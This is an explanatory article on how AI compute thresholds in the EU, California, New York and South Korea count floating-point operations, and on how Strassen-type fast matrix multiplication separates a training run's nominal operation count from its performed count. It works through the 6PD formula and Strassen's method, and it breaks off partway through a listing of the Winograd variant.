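# Compute thresholds in floating-point operations and fast matrix multiplication

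## Why training compute is mostly matrix multiplication

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in a law or policy. Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, a very large collection of numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. If training takes more operations than the threshold, the developer acquires duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities and protecting it from theft. Three thresholds recur. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model that produces language, images or video as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. The United States' Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked, set its threshold at 10^26.

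Lawmakers would rather set thresholds by capability, but nobody can measure a model's capability before the model exists. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best first filter available. A developer can estimate it before training starts and calculate it before release, and the company renting out the chips can check it without seeing the model's design. It also rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. The European Commission gives the more practical reason that training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of its training data into one number, so the law needs one threshold instead of two.

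The link between compute and capability rests on experiments with models of many sizes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss, a score of how badly a model predicts text. With model size and data in the right proportion, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Practical abilities can improve much faster than loss falls. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Versions trained with little compute scored near zero on an arithmetic test, and scores jumped well above chance at about 2×10^22 operations.

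Training compute is still a rough proxy, since some specialised biology models need little of it and could do harm. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, adds that the proxy has weakened since the EU drafted its Act, when the first and largest stage of training took 90–99% of the total. Heim and Koessler accept that the proxy is rough, and want thresholds to trigger scrutiny rather than to settle which safeguards a model needs.

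### The count and the speed

A computer stores a floating-point number as a set of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Adding or multiplying two such numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The number of FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures how fast a chip performs it.

Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip common in AI training, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, it performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 chip-weeks, or a thousand chips running for a year. Real runs take longer because they often reach only between a third and a little over half of the peak speed.

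Summaries often confuse the number of operations with the number per second, partly because "FLOPs" can mean either. A guide by EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, gives total compute in floating-point operations and then, a few lines later, gives hardware throughput "in FLOPs". The distinction matters in law because Executive Order 14110 had a threshold of each kind, one for the operations in a training run and another for the speed of a computing cluster. The older unit "petaflop-day" is also confusing because it sounds like a speed but is a count of 8.64×10^19 operations.

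Operation counts can also be off by a factor of two, because chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction. Chip makers count that instruction as two operations when they quote peak speeds, but Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some profilers (programs that measure what other programs do) count it as one. A threshold count should include both operations.

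### What one matrix product costs

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two of them by the schoolbook method, take each row of the first with each column of the second, multiply the numbers pair by pair, and add up the results. Let the first matrix have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The four entries of the product are:

- top left: 1×5 + 2×7 = 19
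- top right: 1×6 + 2×8 = 22
- bottom left: 3×5 + 4×7 = 43
- bottom right: 3×6 + 4×8 = 50

That makes 8 multiplications and 4 additions, 12 operations in all.

In general the first matrix has m rows and k columns, and the second has k rows and n columns. The product has m×n entries, and each of them takes k multiplications and k−1 additions. The exact total is mn(2k−1), or 2mkn − mn. Everyone in the field drops the last term and writes 2mkn. For the 2×2 case the short formula gives 16 instead of 12, which is a poor estimate, but for GPT-3, where k is often 12,288, the error is one part in about 25,000. (A chip that starts each running sum at zero does perform all k additions, and then 2mkn is exact.)

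Doubling all three dimensions of a matrix product multiplies the operations by eight, but the numbers to fetch and store by only four. Large products therefore keep a chip calculating instead of waiting for memory. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, says this is much of the reason designers build models out of matrix products.

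### From one layer to 6PD

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The model consists of layers, which mainly multiply these lists by matrices of parameters called weights. A weight matrix W with k rows and n columns has kn parameters. When a layer processes m tokens at once, their lists form the rows of a matrix X.

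In the forward pass the model makes its predictions, and the layer computes X times W. In the backward pass, training works out how the loss would change if each number in the model changed slightly. The layer receives from the layer above a matrix G, which holds that information for each of the layer's outputs, and from G it must compute two things: how to change its own weights, and what to hand down to the layer below. Each takes another matrix product. (Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped.)

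| Product | Result | Dimensions | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| X · W | the layer's output | (m×k) · (k×n) | 2mkn |
| Xᵀ · G | how the loss changes with each weight | (k×m) · (m×n) | 2mkn |
| G · Wᵀ | how the loss changes with each input | (m×n) · (n×k) | 2mkn |

The three have the same cost because they use the same three dimensions in a different order. Together they take 6mkn operations, which is 6 for every parameter and every token: 2 forward and 4 backward. Add this up over all the weight matrices and all the training data, and the result is the formula that most estimates of training compute start from:

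C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula comes from Kaplan and colleagues. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, still derives its compute budget in the same three steps.

For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the European Commission calculates training compute of 6 × 3.8×10^9 × 3.3×10^12 ≈ 7.5×10^22 FLOP, a little under its lowest threshold. By the same formula, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold after about 16.7 trillion tokens.

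### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission from 6PD is itself matrix multiplication. Nearly all large language models are transformers, in which each token gathers information from the other tokens in its context, the text that the model reads at once. This step, called attention, compares tokens using two further matrix products. 6PD leaves them out because they involve no parameters, and the number of operations they require per token grows with the length of the context.

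*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives operation counts in terms of h, the model's width (the length of the list that represents a token), and s, the number of tokens in the context. In the forward pass, the weight matrices of one layer take 24h² operations per token, two for each of their 12h² parameters. Attention adds 4sh operations, or s/(6h) of that amount. For GPT-3, with a width of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens, attention adds 2.8%.

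Attention takes a larger share of the operations when contexts are long. For the layer design now common, which has more parameters at the same width, How To Scale Your Model puts the ratio of attention operations to those counted by 6PD at s/8h, where s is the context length and h is the width. A model of width 8,192 trained throughout on contexts of 131,072 tokens would therefore use twice as many operations for attention as 6PD counts, so 6PD would include only a third of the total. Kaplan and colleagues count half as many operations for attention, which would fit a model where each token attends only to earlier ones, but 6PD would still include only about half of the total.

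The European Commission's guidelines restrict the formula to "large" models, defined as those with far more parameters than one twelfth of the tokens in their context. This seems to be a mistake, because Kaplan and colleagues compare the context with the model's width instead. Under the Commission's definition, a model with a billion parameters counts as large for any context well short of 12 billion tokens, so the test rules out nothing. Width is the appropriate measure when counting compute for a long-context run.

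The computations that are not matrix products take very few operations by comparison. They include normalisation, which rescales each token's list of numbers; the softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions; and the simple non-linear functions inside each layer. *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models* (2026) includes code that counts 7 operations per number for a normalisation, 3 per attention score for the softmax, and 10 per number for the non-linear function. At GPT-3's dimensions, with two normalisations per layer, these add up to about 0.035% of the operations used to multiply by the weight matrices.

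The optimiser, the rule that updates the parameters, accounts for even less of the compute. Adam, the usual choice, needs about a dozen operations per parameter, but only once per batch of data. Kaplan and colleagues used batches of 524,288 tokens, for which the matrix products take some 3 million operations per parameter. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, would accept any set of approximations that changes the total by less than 5%, and it lists normalisation as an example.

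For mixture-of-experts models, P must count only the parameters that each token uses. Each layer of such a model holds many parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a small gating network sends each token to a few of them, often two. If a model has 400 billion parameters and each token uses 40 billion, setting P to 400 billion overstates the compute tenfold. The European Commission offers 6PD, with P as the total number of parameters, only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

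### One run, two counts

The derivation above has a hidden assumption in the figure 2mkn, which is the cost of the schoolbook method. It is not the least that a matrix product can cost: in 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and the trick extends to large matrices cut into blocks. The formula 6PD contains the size of the model and the amount of data, and nothing about how the chips did the multiplying. A run that uses a method like Strassen's therefore has two different operation counts:

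- The **nominal count** is the number of operations the run would need if every matrix product were done by the schoolbook method. 6PD estimates it, with a correction for attention where contexts are long.
- The **performed count** is the number of operations the chips actually carried out.

Engineers already keep two similar counts of operations for another reason. To save memory, many training runs discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the number of operations per parameter and token from 6 to 8. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) therefore separates "model FLOPs", which depend only on the model, from "hardware FLOPs", which the chips perform. In its test of a model the size of GPT-3, which repeated only a small part of the work, the chips reached 51.4% of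 peak speed measured in model FLOPs and 52.8% measured in hardware FLOPs. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude such repeated work from training compute, as does the nominal count.

Recomputation raises the number of operations performed above the nominal count, while fast multiplication can lower it enough that the calculated speed exceeds the hardware's peak. *Communication-Optimal Parallel Algorithm for Strassen's Matrix Multiplication* (2012) describes a test on a Cray supercomputer whose nodes had a peak of 36.8 billion FLOP/s each. The program reached 49.1 billion "effective" FLOP/s per node, a third above the peak. This figure was calculated by dividing the schoolbook count, 2n³ for two n×n matrices, by the time taken, but the program had performed fewer operations than that. TOP500, the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, avoids the problem by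 fixing the operation count for its test and excluding Strassen's method.

The difference between the nominal and performed counts can determine whether a model exceeds a threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. The nominal count is 1.02×10^25 operations, just over the EU's threshold of 10^25. If a faster method saved a tenth of the operations, the performed count for the same training run would be 9.2×10^24, which is below the threshold.

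The case for compute thresholds bears on whether a regulator should use the nominal or the performed count. Kaplan and colleagues calculated compute from the number of parameters and tokens, so the relation they found between compute and loss applies to the nominal count. Heim and Koessler say that a developer who cuts training compute to escape a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, but they limit this claim to "a given model architecture and training algorithm". Fast multiplication changes neither the parameters nor the data, so it lowers the performed count and leaves the model as capable as before, unless its rounding errors spoil the training.

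## What each rule tells a developer to count

The EU, California, New York and South Korea all have laws with a threshold in arithmetic operations. None of the four laws words its threshold in a way that settles whether a developer should report the nominal count or the performed count. Legislators mostly wrote of computation "used" for training, which fits the performed count better, but nothing suggests that they were thinking of fast matrix multiplication. The European Commission has published detailed instructions for the count, but they support both readings.

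### The EU's AI Act

Article 51(2) of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The threshold has not changed since the Act was passed in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, including that summer's amendments. Those amendments, made by the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change Article 51 or the definition of a floating-point operation. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted the threshold updated and that the Commission had not committed to doing so.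 The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of a November meeting of its scientific advisers, mentions first enforcement actions but no work on the threshold.

On a plain reading, "computation used" means the computation that took place, which is the performed count. Article 51(3) gives this reading some support because it requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". A faster way to multiply matrices is an algorithmic improvement, so the legislators' remedy would be to change the 10^25 threshold and keep the same way of counting. But they were probably thinking of better training methods, which get more capability from the same number of operations.

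The purpose of the threshold favours the nominal count. A recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law, explains the threshold. The text, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, treats cumulative computation as one of several "relevant approximations for model capabilities". Fast multiplication should leave a model as capable as before, so it would be odd to presume systemic risk for one run and not for another that differs only in how the chips multiply.

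A developer who gets below 10^25 by changing the algorithm may still have the duties. Crossing the threshold only creates a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Recital 111 lists the kind of evidence the Commission should weigh, including the size and quality of the training data, the number of users and the model's level of autonomy, none of which depends on the multiplication algorithm.

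### Assignments as operations

The Act defines a floating-point operation more broadly than usual. Article 3(67), on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". An assignment stores a value in a variable. Engineers do not normally count assignments as FLOP, and chip makers leave them out of the peak speeds they quote.

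Taken literally, the definition would greatly raise the count. The basic step of a schoolbook matrix product multiplies two numbers, adds the result to a running total and stores the new total. This is usually counted as two operations, but it is three if the assignment counts too, so a run with a usual count of 6.7×10^24 would reach the threshold of 10^25. If the program also stores the product before adding it, the step has two assignments and the count doubles to four, so a usual count of 5×10^24 would be enough.

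The literal count also depends on details unrelated to the model. Copying a number from memory to the processor is arguably an assignment, and how often this happens depends on the chip's memory and how the programmer arranged the work. Two developers could therefore train identical models on identical data and get very different totals.

A literal reading would not remove the advantage of a Strassen-type algorithm either. Such an algorithm computes fewer block products, so it also avoids the assignments inside the products it skips. Its extra additions require extra assignments, but for large matrices these are few compared with the assignments it avoids.

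The European Commission does not apply the literal reading in its examples. For six of the eight models in its annex, it uses 6PD, where the 6 covers only multiplications and additions. For the other two, it starts from the chip's peak speed, which excludes assignments. A developer can reasonably follow the examples, but the Act still contains the wider definition, and the Commission's guidelines cannot change it.

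The definition is also narrower than the American ones in that it mentions only floating-point numbers. Some chips can multiply matrices of integers, and a developer who trained a model partly in integer arithmetic could argue that those operations do not count. They would count under 6PD, because the formula does not depend on how the numbers are stored.

### What goes into the EU total

The annex to the guidelines begins with what to include. For the 10^23 threshold, above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose, training compute means the compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. For the 10^25 threshold it means the cumulative compute, and the general rule is to include everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. (A consultation draft had suggested 10^22 for the lower threshold, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The Commission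 raised it because several of the models behind that figure were research projects by universities and non-profits.)

Synthetic data makes the two totals differ. If a developer trains on text that another model generated, and that text is not publicly accessible, the cumulative total includes the forward passes that produced it, as well as those that produced any discarded text. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens, and the developer keeps a tenth of them to train a second model of the same size. Generation takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, or 2×10^23 in total, which is more than three times the 6×10^22 operations needed to train on the kept tokens.

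The European Commission also lists compute that a provider may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them
- training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs during training
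- recomputing activations to save memory

The exclusion of recomputation matters most for the choice between the two counts. A pure performed count would include recomputation, but the Commission leaves it out, so the total doesn't depend on how much memory a developer chooses to save. The choice of multiplication algorithm also changes the work and is meant to leave the result unchanged, so a developer could argue by analogy for the nominal count. The analogy has a weakness, because the Commission excludes work that a run performs beyond what it needs, while a nominal count would add work that nobody performed.

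### The two EU methods

A provider may count by tracking the chips or by working from the model's design. The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L is the duration of use in seconds, H is a chip's peak speed in FLOP/s and U is the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. One of the examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100. With a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%, the formula gives 200,000 × 3,600 × 3×10^14 × 0.5, or about 10^23 operations.

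The Commission assumed the 50% in this example, and the annex does not define utilisation. A developer could obtain the figure in at least three ways:

- Divide the schoolbook operations by the time taken and the peak speed. Putting this utilisation into the formula simply returns the nominal count.
- Read the number of operations from counters on the chips. This gives the performed count, from which the developer would still have to subtract recomputation.
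- Take the "GPU utilisation" that common monitoring software displays. This is usually the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all. It can be close to 100% on a chip that reaches half its peak speed, so the result would be far too high.

The first two give the same count for a run that uses only the schoolbook method, once the developer has subtracted recomputation. Their counts differ when the run uses a Strassen-type algorithm, and the annex gives no reason to prefer either.

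The architecture-based method has the same ambiguity. The European Commission describes it as an estimate, "based on the relevant model's architecture", of the "number of operations performed". The architecture determines the sizes of the matrices but not how the chips multiply them, so it cannot determine the number of operations performed unless one assumes a multiplication algorithm. The annex never mentions one.

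The method's general formula multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in a full pass, forward and backward. A developer could use the operations of a Strassen-type algorithm in this formula to get a performed count. The annex also gives an approximation, 6PD, for some large dense transformers, but 6PD can produce only the nominal count.

The Commission most likely saw no conflict, because there is none for a run that uses schoolbook matrix multiplication. Its examples show what it accepts in practice, and 6PD is enough for most of them. A developer who used a Strassen-type algorithm and reported 6PD would be following the guidelines as written. If the developer instead reported the lower count of operations performed, it could cite the word "performed" and the wording of the Act.

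All operations count equally under the annex, whatever their precision. An 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one, although it takes less circuitry and many chips do it about twice as fast. A developer using the hardware-based method must therefore use the value of H for the number format used in the run. Lowering the precision saves time and money but does not lower the count, whereas a Strassen-type algorithm can lower the performed count.

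### The 30% margin

Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty. The European Commission says it allows this margin because a precise estimate can be difficult, for example when training is not yet complete.

If a provider reports 9×10^24 operations, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3×10^24 to 1.17×10^25. That range includes the threshold, and the annex has no rule for such cases.

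One level of a Strassen-type algorithm replaces eight block multiplications with seven, so the performed count is at best 12.5% below the nominal count. The nominal count is therefore at most 14.3% above the performed count, well within the margin. With two levels, the performed count could fall to 49/64 of the nominal count, which would put the nominal count 30.6% above it, just outside the margin. The algorithm's extra additions make the real difference somewhat smaller.

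The choice of count still matters, because the error margin only allows for uncertainty about a quantity. A developer who has calculated a nominal count of 1.02×10^25 and a performed count of 9.2×10^24 knows both quantities, but not which one the law refers to.

The guidelines cannot settle the question either, because they do not bind providers and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A technical standard could settle the counting method, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. Until the method is settled, a developer near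 the threshold is safest documenting both counts and treating the larger one as decisive. For a run that uses a Strassen-type algorithm, the larger count is normally the nominal one.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). By the definition in the AGORA database's *California SB 53* (2025), a foundation model is a frontier model if its training passed 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point, "using a quantity of computing power" above that number.

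The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition does not mention synthetic data, recomputation or error margins, or specify a counting method. The same training run can therefore have a higher total under the EU's rules than under California's, even if the developer and regulator both use the schoolbook method throughout.

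The word "integer" covers the integer arithmetic that the EU definition leaves out. Read literally, it also covers the operations programs use to track memory addresses and count repeated steps, which nobody can have intended. A sensible count includes only the arithmetic on the model's numbers, but a developer has to supply that limit.

As in the EU, the verb "used" favours the performed count, because it refers to the computing the chips actually did. The definition of a developer is less clear, because it includes anyone who has started to train a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. At that stage the developer can calculate the nominal count from the planned model size and amount of data. To predict the performed count, the developer would also need to know which matrix products the software will speed up and how many levels of recursion it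 will use.

California could settle the question by updating its definitions. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to do so by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. AGORA's text of the law requires it to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complex the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. All three considerations favour the nominal count. An outsider who knows the size of a model and the amount of its training data can calculate 6PD, but needs access to the software or the chips to establish how many operations the run performed.

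New York's RAISE Act now uses the same threshold, though its first version differed. According to National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the bill that passed in 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 "computational operations", such as integer or floating-point operations, if the compute also cost more than $100 million. A Strassen-type algorithm would have lowered that cost only to the extent that it saved chip time.

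The legislature then repealed that text and wrote a new one, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The new text still defines a frontier model by 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Revenue above $500 million makes the model's developer a "large" frontier developer, with further duties. AI Law Wiki's description of the change as a shift from a compute-based to a revenue-based threshold is therefore misleading. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that later training counts towards the compute total, as in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind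 anyone.

The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" is older than both laws. It appears in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 and in the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, as recorded in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. That bill set a separate threshold for fine-tuning a covered model, which was 3×10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million. A federal export rule of January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, applied a threshold of 10^26 operations to exports of model weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

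### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* translates the draft decree's threshold as cumulative computation "used for learning" of "not less than" 10^26 floating-point operations. Like the EU's similar wording, this favours counting the operations actually performed, without ruling out the other count. Operators of covered systems may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

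The number of operations is only one condition. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that combined it with risk-based criteria, and ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* reports that a system must meet every criterion before the duties apply. This makes the choice of count more important than in the EU. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold, whereas in Korea a system that falls short of 10^26 fails one of the necessary conditions, however capable it is. (ZwillGen gives the threshold in operations "per second", which would make it a speed. The draft decree sets a total.)

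### The rules compared

The table covers the laws in force or about to take effect. The Commission's guidelines are on a separate row because they are not binding.

| Rule | Threshold | Kind of operation | Counting method given | Consequence for a Strassen-type run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | more than 10^25 | floating-point, with assignments in the definition | none in the Act | "Used" favours the performed count, so a run could fall below the line; the Commission can still designate the model |
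| EU guidelines, annex | applies to 10^23 and 10^25 | floating-point, all precisions equal | any method within 30%; chips × time × peak speed × utilisation, or a count from the architecture | 6PD gives the nominal count; the other formulas can give either |
| California, SB 53 | more than 10^26 | integer or floating-point | none | Unsettled; "using" favours the performed count, and no other route covers a model below the line |
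| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | more than 10^26 | integer or floating-point | none in the definition | As in California |
| South Korea, decree under the AI Basic Act | at least 10^26 | floating-point | none in the wording of the threshold | Unsettled; a system below the line fails a necessary condition |

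## Counting the operations in a Strassen-type product

The savings from a Strassen-type algorithm in each matrix product determine how far a training run's performed count can fall below its nominal count. For large matrices, one level of Strassen's method saves almost exactly an eighth of the operations. For small ones, it takes more operations than the schoolbook method because it needs extra additions, which are also floating-point operations. Anyone checking a developer's figure therefore needs a formula that includes both multiplications and additions.

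### Seven products instead of eight

Strassen (1969), in *Gaussian Elimination is not Optimal*, set out the method in three pages. (The editor's introduction to a later reprint suggests that Strassen may have been trying to prove the opposite, that nothing beats the schoolbook number of multiplications.)

Take the two matrices from the earlier example. A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). A12 means the entry of A in row 1, column 2. The schoolbook method multiplies eight pairs of entries. Strassen's method first adds or subtracts entries within each matrix, then multiplies seven pairs of the results:

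| Product | Factor from A | Factor from B | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | A11 + A22 | B11 + B22 | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| M2 | A21 + A22 | B11 | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| M3 | A11 | B12 − B22 | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| M4 | A22 | B21 − B11 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| M5 | A11 + A12 | B22 | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| M6 | A21 − A11 | B11 + B12 | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| M7 | A12 − A22 | B21 + B22 | (−2) × 15 = −30 |

The four entries of the result, C, then need only additions and subtractions:

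- top left: C11 = M1 + M4 − M5 + M7 = 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19
- top right: C12 = M3 + M5 = −2 + 24 = 22
- bottom left: C21 = M2 + M4 = 35 + 8 = 43
- bottom right: C22 = M1 − M2 + M3 + M6 = 65 − 35 − 2 + 22 = 50

The schoolbook method gave the same four numbers. Multiplying out the formulas shows that they hold for any entries. The top right entry, M3 + M5, expands to A11·B12 − A11·B22 + A11·B22 + A12·B22. The two middle terms cancel, leaving A11·B12 + A12·B22, which is the schoolbook formula. The other three entries work out the same way, some with more terms to cancel.

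Forming the factors takes 10 additions or subtractions, and combining the products takes 8. (A subtraction counts as one operation, as an addition does, so "additions" covers both from here on.) The total is 7 multiplications and 18 additions, or 25 operations. The schoolbook method needs 8 multiplications and 4 additions, or 12 operations. On single numbers, then, Strassen's method saves one multiplication but needs 14 more additions, a net increase of 13 operations.

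### Why it pays on blocks

Strassen's formulas still hold when the entries are matrices, so they also apply to an n×n matrix divided into four blocks, each with n/2 rows and n/2 columns. Although X·Y and Y·X are generally different for matrices, the same terms cancel as before because every product has its factor from A on the left and its factor from B on the right.

Adding two h×h blocks takes h² operations, one for each pair of entries. Multiplying them by the schoolbook method takes 2h³ − h², which is 2h − 1 times as many. If n is 16,384, then h is 8,192, and one block product takes as many operations as 16,383 block additions. Strassen's method uses seven block products instead of eight but needs 14 extra block additions, which at this size offset less than a thousandth of the operations saved.

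Strassen's method reduces additions as well as multiplications here, because the block product it avoids would have taken about 5.5×10^11 multiplications and nearly the same number of additions.

The seven block products are themselves matrix products, so a program can apply the method again to compute each one. Two levels of the method require 49 products of blocks with a quarter of the original side length, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method.

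### Encode, multiply, decode

All Strassen-type algorithms have the same structure. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *FalconGEMM*, which presents software for running such algorithms on several kinds of chip, divide it into four stages. Cut A into a grid of m×k blocks and B into a grid of k×n blocks. Then, for each r from 1 to R:

1. Encode A: Ã(r) = Σ U(r,i,l) · A(i,l), summed over all blocks of A.
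2. Encode B: B̃(r) = Σ V(r,l,j) · B(l,j), summed over all blocks of B.
3. Multiply: H(r) = Ã(r) · B̃(r).

Once all R products are ready, the last stage decodes them into the blocks of the result:

4. Decode: C(i,j) = Σ W(r,i,j) · H(r), summed over all R products.

U, V and W are fixed tables of coefficients, called tensors because each has three indices. In most algorithms the coefficients are −1, 0 or 1. For Strassen's M7, U has a 1 for A12, a −1 for A22 and zeros for the other two blocks. V has a 1 for B21 and a 1 for B22. W has a 1 for C11 and zeros elsewhere, because M7 is added only to the top left block of the result.

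R, the number of block multiplications, is the rank of the method. The schoolbook method also fits this form, with R = mkn, or 8 for a 2×2 grid. Strassen's method is ⟨2,2,2;7⟩, and applying it at two levels gives a single method, ⟨4,4,4;49⟩. Mathematicians also use "rank" for the smallest R that any method can achieve on a given grid. For a 2×2 grid this is 7, because Winograd and Hopcroft–Kerr proved that six multiplications are not enough, as *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (Andreini, Bernardi and colleagues, 2026) recalls. Methods with a lower rank for their size than repeated Strassen need larger grids.

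The coefficients also give the number of additions a method needs. Summing t blocks takes t − 1 additions. Strassen's U has 12 nonzero coefficients spread over 7 sums, so encoding A takes 5 additions, and encoding B also takes 5. W has 12 nonzero coefficients spread over 4 sums, so decoding takes 8. The total is 18. Scaling by a coefficient such as 1/2 would take a separate operation, so Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) count scalings together with additions in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*.

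Some published figures are higher than 18 because they are for a slightly different task. Course notes from UT Austin give 22 additions because their program adds the product to numbers already stored in C, as training software does when it accumulates weight changes over several batches. The schoolbook method also needs four more block additions for this task, so the difference is still 14.

### The recursion formula

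Let F(n) be the number of operations needed to multiply two n×n matrices. Each level replaces one product by seven products of half the size and 18 block additions:

F(n) = 7·F(n/2) + 18·(n/2)²

A program stops recursing after d levels and multiplies the remaining blocks by the schoolbook method. Each block has b = n/2^d rows and columns, and each product takes 2b³ − b² floating-point operations.

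The additions at the first level take 18·(n/2)², or 4.5n² operations. The second level has seven times as many additions, on blocks with a quarter as many entries, so it takes 7/4 as many operations, about 7.9n². Each further level again takes 7/4 as many as the one before. Over d levels the sum is 6n²·((7/4)^d − 1), and adding the 7^d schoolbook products gives the full count:

F(n) = 7^d·(2b³ − b²) + 6n²·((7/4)^d − 1)

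Strassen gives the same total, with multiplications and additions listed separately.

For 4×4 matrices and two levels, b is 1 and the formula gives 49 + 198 = 247 operations. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications and 48 additions, or 112 operations. The Strassen-type product therefore uses 23% fewer multiplications but more than twice as many operations in total. Claims about fast matrix multiplication often give only the number of multiplications, which can't be compared with a threshold that counts both multiplications and additions.

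If the recursion continues down to single numbers, the formula simplifies to 7·n^2.807 − 6n², where 2.807 is the base-2 logarithm of 7. The schoolbook count is about 2n³. Strassen's method has a smaller exponent but a larger leading coefficient, so full recursion uses fewer operations only when n is fairly large.

### Forms with fewer additions

The rank of 7 is fixed for 2×2 blocks, but the number of additions is not. The best-known improvement is the Winograd variant, which needs 15 additions because it reuses sums it has already formed. Huss-Lederman, Jacobson and colleagues (1996), in *Implementation of Strassen's Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication*, credit it to M. Paterson and list its steps:

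- from A: S1 = A21 + A22, S2 = S1 − A11, S3 = A11 − A21, S4 = A12 − S2
- from B: T1 = B12 − B11, T2 = B22 − T1, T3 = B22 − B12, T4 = B21 − T2
- products: P1 = A11·B11, P2 = A12·B21, P3 = S1·T1, P4 = S2·T2, P5 = S3·T3, P6 = S4·B22, P7 = A22·T4
- sums: U1 = P1 + P2, U2 = P1 + P4, U3 = U2 + P5, U4 = U3 + P7, U5 = U3 + P3, U6 = U2 + P3, U7 = U6 + P6

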